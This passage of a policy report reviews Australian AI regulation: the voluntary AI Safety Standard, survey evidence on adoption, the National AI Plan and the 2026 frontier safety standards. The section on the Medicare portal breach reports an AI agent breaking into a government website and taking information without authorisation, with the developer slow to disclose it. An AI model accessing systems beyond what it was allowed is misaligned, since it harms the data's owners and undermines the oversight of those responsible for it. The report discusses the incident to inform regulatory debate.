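The government was also inconsistent about how likely a law was. Its news release, reproduced in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, said the Standard gave businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails", as if the decision had been made. The Standard's disclaimer said it did not commit the government to any course of action. If no law followed, a company that had spent money preparing would still get safer systems, but it might have to compete with others that had spent nothing.

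### Were the guardrails too general?

The Actuaries Institute, which represents professionals who assess financial and other risks, replied to the department in *Consultation on mandatory guardrails for safe and responsible AI* (2024). Its chief executive, Elayne Grace, and the actuary Chris Dolman explained its objections in CEDA's *AI regulation in Australia*. They argued that, at that point, the people who build and run AI systems could not consistently tell which ones were high-risk and would not know what to do about those that were.

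On the first question, Grace and Dolman argued that AI can fail unpredictably and that many systems change over time, so two trained people with the same information could reasonably disagree about how likely or severe the harm would be. They also thought the definition of general-purpose AI would include many harmless systems that companies use internally. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank also asked for clearer definitions.

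On the second, they called the guardrails reasonable "headlines" that lacked the detail needed to apply them. They warned that using the guardrails bluntly could harm the public, for example in safety systems. They preferred a broad menu of guardrails, from which an organisation would use those that matched its system's risks.

The department had partly anticipated this in the proposals paper, which said the guardrails had to be flexible because systems carry different risks and good practice changes. Technical standards would supply the detail, and meeting them could count as evidence of compliance, as it does under EU law. The payments industry body AusPayNet generally supported the approach. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it said the proposals sought to balance consistency with proportionality.

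This answers the second question well, but not the first. ManufaxCo can learn from a standard how to measure missed hazards, but not whether its system would count as high-risk under Australian law. A list of high-risk uses would have settled many of these cases, though it might have included some harmless ones. Even with detailed standards, someone would have to decide how many missed hazards are too many.

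## Has voluntary guidance been enough, and what has Australia done since?

The best evidence on whether Australian organisations follow voluntary guidance is the Responsible AI Index, a survey the research company Fifth Quadrant has run since 2021. It has found that most organisations agree with responsible AI but have adopted only about a third of the practices it involves. Their average score didn't rise after the Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out. Even so, the government moved away from its mandatory guardrails in December 2025. It returned to compulsory rules in 2026, this time mainly for large data centres and the companies that build the most advanced AI.

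### The Responsible AI Index

In the 2024 Index, 78% of organisations agreed with statements about using AI responsibly, but only 29% had put the matching practices in place. Organisations had adopted an average of 12 of the 38 practices on Fifth Quadrant's list.

The next survey, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), ran in April and May 2025, about seven months after the Standard's release. In it, 418 people from a commercial panel who had a say over their organisation's AI strategy completed a 15-minute online questionnaire. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that were using AI or introducing it. The National AI Centre sponsored the survey, and Fifth Quadrant extended the list to 45 practices to match the ten guardrails.

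An organisation got two points for each practice it had in place and one for each practice it planned. Fifth Quadrant then converted the points to a score out of 100 and sorted the organisations into four groups.

| Group | Score | Share of organisations | Average number of practices in place (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–24 | 17% | 4–5 |
| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 11–12 |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 23% | 18–19 |
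| Leading | 70–100 | 12% | 32–33 |

This scoring is generous. An organisation that had done nothing but planned to do everything would score 50 and count as "implementing".

Even so, the average score was 43, one point lower than in 2024. The leading group grew by four percentage points, but the implementing group shrank by five. Judging by the group averages, a typical organisation had about 14 of the 45 practices in place, just under a third and almost the same proportion as the year before.

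Organisations were also more confident than their practices justified. In the 2025 survey, 58% were confident about human oversight of their AI, but only 23% had fully implemented it. In the emerging group, 81% said they had implemented AI standards or guidelines, although organisations in that group had only four or five of the 45 practices in place. A company that says it follows a standard may therefore follow very few of its recommendations.

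Fifth Quadrant published a further set of results in 2026, from an online tool that lets organisations assess themselves. Nearly 250 had used it, with an average score of 44. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, the most common practices were about leadership and planning. For example, 53% had involved their business leaders in responsible AI and 45% had a risk or governance committee. Practices that catch problems after a system goes live were much rarer:

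- 21% had a way for members of the public to seek a remedy if an AI system harmed them.
- 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences, new risks or a decline in a system's performance.
- 17% had oversight designed for systems that learn or act on their own.

More organisations were planning these safeguards, including 34% that intended to start monitoring for declining performance.

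### What the surveys can and can't show

Surveys like these record what managers say their organisations do, but not whether a bias test was any good, whether anyone acted on the result or whether fewer people came to harm. Managers have some reason to make their employer look good, so the true figures may be lower. On the other hand, a chief information officer may not know everything other departments do.

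The comparison between practices is more reliable than the overall score, because managers who exaggerate probably do so about both committees and monitoring. Exaggeration is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 45% and 20%.

The 2025 sample also left out businesses with fewer than 20 employees, which are most Australian businesses and include many of those Solar most wanted to help. The 2026 results are weaker evidence because organisations chose to take part. The emerging group made up 31% of the 2026 sample, compared with 17% in 2025, and the leading group made up 21%, compared with 12%. Having more organisations at both ends happened to produce a similar average, so the sample had changed considerably even though Fifth Quadrant argued that the two averages, 43 and 44, were close enough to suggest "a fair reading of the national picture".

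We can't tell from either set of results what the Standard achieved. Average scores didn't improve, but seven months is a short time to change how a large organisation works. Newcomers to AI also lower the average. In 2025, organisations that had used AI for at least four years scored 54, while those with less experience scored 42. The Standard could have helped many organisations while new users kept the average flat.

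A rise would have been just as hard to interpret. Between the two surveys, companies were also gaining experience with AI, reading about others' failures and getting new demands from customers and foreign regulators. Some may have adopted the guardrails because they expected Parliament to make them compulsory, in which case the prospect of a law would explain part of the rise. To measure the Standard's effect, researchers would have to follow the same organisations over time and compare those that used it with similar ones that didn't.

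### The case for binding rules

Reset.Tech, a policy organisation that works on the harms of digital technology, rejects both voluntary models and co-regulation. The 2026 results help explain why someone might take this position. A governance committee is fairly cheap and easy to show to a board or a customer. A complaints process for the public costs money, brings bad news and mainly helps people who may not be customers, so companies have less reason to pay for one unless their competitors must too. Co-regulation adds penalties but still lets the industry set its own duties, and the industry is unlikely to choose expensive ones.

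The Gradient Institute, which helped create the Standard, had a different criticism. It said the government's 2023 approach missed the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones available. The discussion paper's draft tiers classified AI by how people used it, but a frontier model can be dangerous because of its capabilities, before anyone has decided what to use it for. A company that pays for access to the model can supervise its own staff, but it can't see how the developer trained or tested the system. The later proposals paper partly addressed this by including developers of general-purpose models.

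### The case against broad AI rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, and the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, warn against broad AI-specific rules. The best argument for their view is that the law should address the harm, whatever technology causes it. A woman turned down for a job because of her sex suffers the same wrong whether a manager or a program rejects her, and discrimination law already applies. Separate AI rules could make companies comply twice and encourage them to keep older software that has the same faults but falls outside the definition of AI.

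A Treasury review supports part of this argument. It found that Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for other goods and services, and identified only minor points to clarify, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan.

But people can use these protections only if they know that something has gone wrong, and the loan applicants in Solar's EY story couldn't have known. The government had concluded in January 2024 that existing laws did too little to prevent harm.

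The objection to broad rules is also weaker against narrow ones. A law covering only a few frontier developers would cost ordinary employers nothing and would address a risk they can't control.

### Guidance instead of guardrails

In October 2025, almost a year after Solar left, the National AI Centre replaced the Standard's ten guardrails with six practices in its Guidance for AI Adoption. The practices are to decide who is accountable, understand the likely impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor systems, and keep humans in control. The guidance is still voluntary, but Fifth Quadrant considers it more prescriptive than the Standard, with more emphasis on checking systems once they are in use.

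The government published its National AI Plan in December 2025. In its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI, and didn't mention the mandatory guardrails. Each regulator would handle AI in its own field, and the government would change particular laws where it found a need. Even the mildest of the three options in the proposals paper would have gone further, by writing the guardrails into existing laws.

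The main new body was an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models, watch for harm, and advise ministers and regulators, but leave enforcement to them. The department also promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, but didn't say what would trigger intervention.

The Australian Government took much the same approach the following April, when it replied to a Senate inquiry into AI. Its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) promised "ongoing review and adaptation of laws".

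### Standards that are laws

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI" and opened an Office of AI in his department to coordinate them. The government intends to make them law in early 2027. Despite the name, they are neither technical standards nor guidance like the Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

The rules at first mostly concerned data centres. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. These requirements would replace non-binding expectations that the government had published only months earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres*.

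Academics writing for the ADM+S Centre, a research centre on automated decision-making, called the announcement a good starting point but said much more was needed on deepfakes, misinformation and unsafe health apps. A week later, ministers listed AI safety priorities that went beyond data centres. According to Fraser (2026), these included a digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reforms, safety at work, and rules for the government's own automated decisions.

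In September, the government asked for comments on the first proposals. The adviser Neely (2026) wrote in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that they covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting. The prime minister's department (PM&C) wanted to attract AI companies as well as regulate them, saying in *Getting it right* (2026) that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment".

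### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as using websites, without a person directing each step. The agent took information without authorisation, and that information has since become public, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), an Associated Press report published by The New Indian Express.

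OpenAI didn't tell the government about the breach until September, when it emailed a generic public inbox (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). OpenAI has apologised for the breach and its response. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Better voluntary guidance for Australian businesses wouldn't have prevented this. The Standard was mainly for organisations that use AI, and the problem here was how a foreign developer controlled its own agent and how long it took to report what had happened. A duty to report quickly would address the delay. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company would support mandatory reporting. Kwon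 also said that OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't.

The committee, which has members from both sides of politics, wrote to Albanese a week later. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also recommended requiring any company that wants to train models in Australia to let security agencies examine new models early, but a company could avoid that condition by training its models elsewhere.

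Albanese's next announcement, on 10 November, went further. The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce them. According to So, companies would have to:

- maintain security controls while developing a model and after releasing it
- identify and reduce its major risks
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
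- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish a safety and security framework and keep to it
- adapt as the technology and the rules change

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough skilled people to do them.

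The breach also tested the claim that existing law is enough. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the agent's actions had broken any Australian law. A review for the government suggested a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors could then concentrate on what the company did to control the model, instead of trying to prove that somebody intended the break-in. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but on this point the review recommended only considering the options.

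### What is law and what is only planned

Some news reports made these plans sound more advanced than they were. One said the government "has established" the regulator, while the Associated Press and Information Age described it as planned. The main measures stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Never became law |
| Guidance for AI Adoption | Published and voluntary |
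| Disclosure of automated decisions under privacy law | Law, with effect from 10 December 2026 |
| Office of AI and AI Safety Institute | Both exist, to coordinate and advise |
| Digital duty of care and further privacy reforms | Draft bills |
| Australian Standards for AI | Planned, with legislation expected in early 2027 |
| AI safety regulator | Planned, with penalties still undecided |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration |

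The parliamentary committee's final report in late November made more than 40 recommendations, none of which are law, according to the business site Dynamic Business. The committee supported the new regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also asked the government to encourage employers to consult staff before introducing AI, because it had heard that workers often feel management imposes it on them.

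The privacy rule is the only new legal duty in the table with a fixed starting date. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely notes that having a human review the result doesn't remove this duty. A loan applicant could learn from the policy that her bank uses such a program, but the rule wouldn't require the bank to test the program for bias or tell her how it had assessed her.

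The new plans also cover different organisations from those the government proposed to regulate in 2024. The mandatory guardrails would have applied to an employer using software to choose between job applicants, and probably to the fictional manufacturer with its safety cameras. The frontier safety duties are for companies like OpenAI. If Parliament passes them as announced, the employer and the manufacturer will still be covered only by existing law, with any targeted changes Parliament makes to it, and six voluntary practices.
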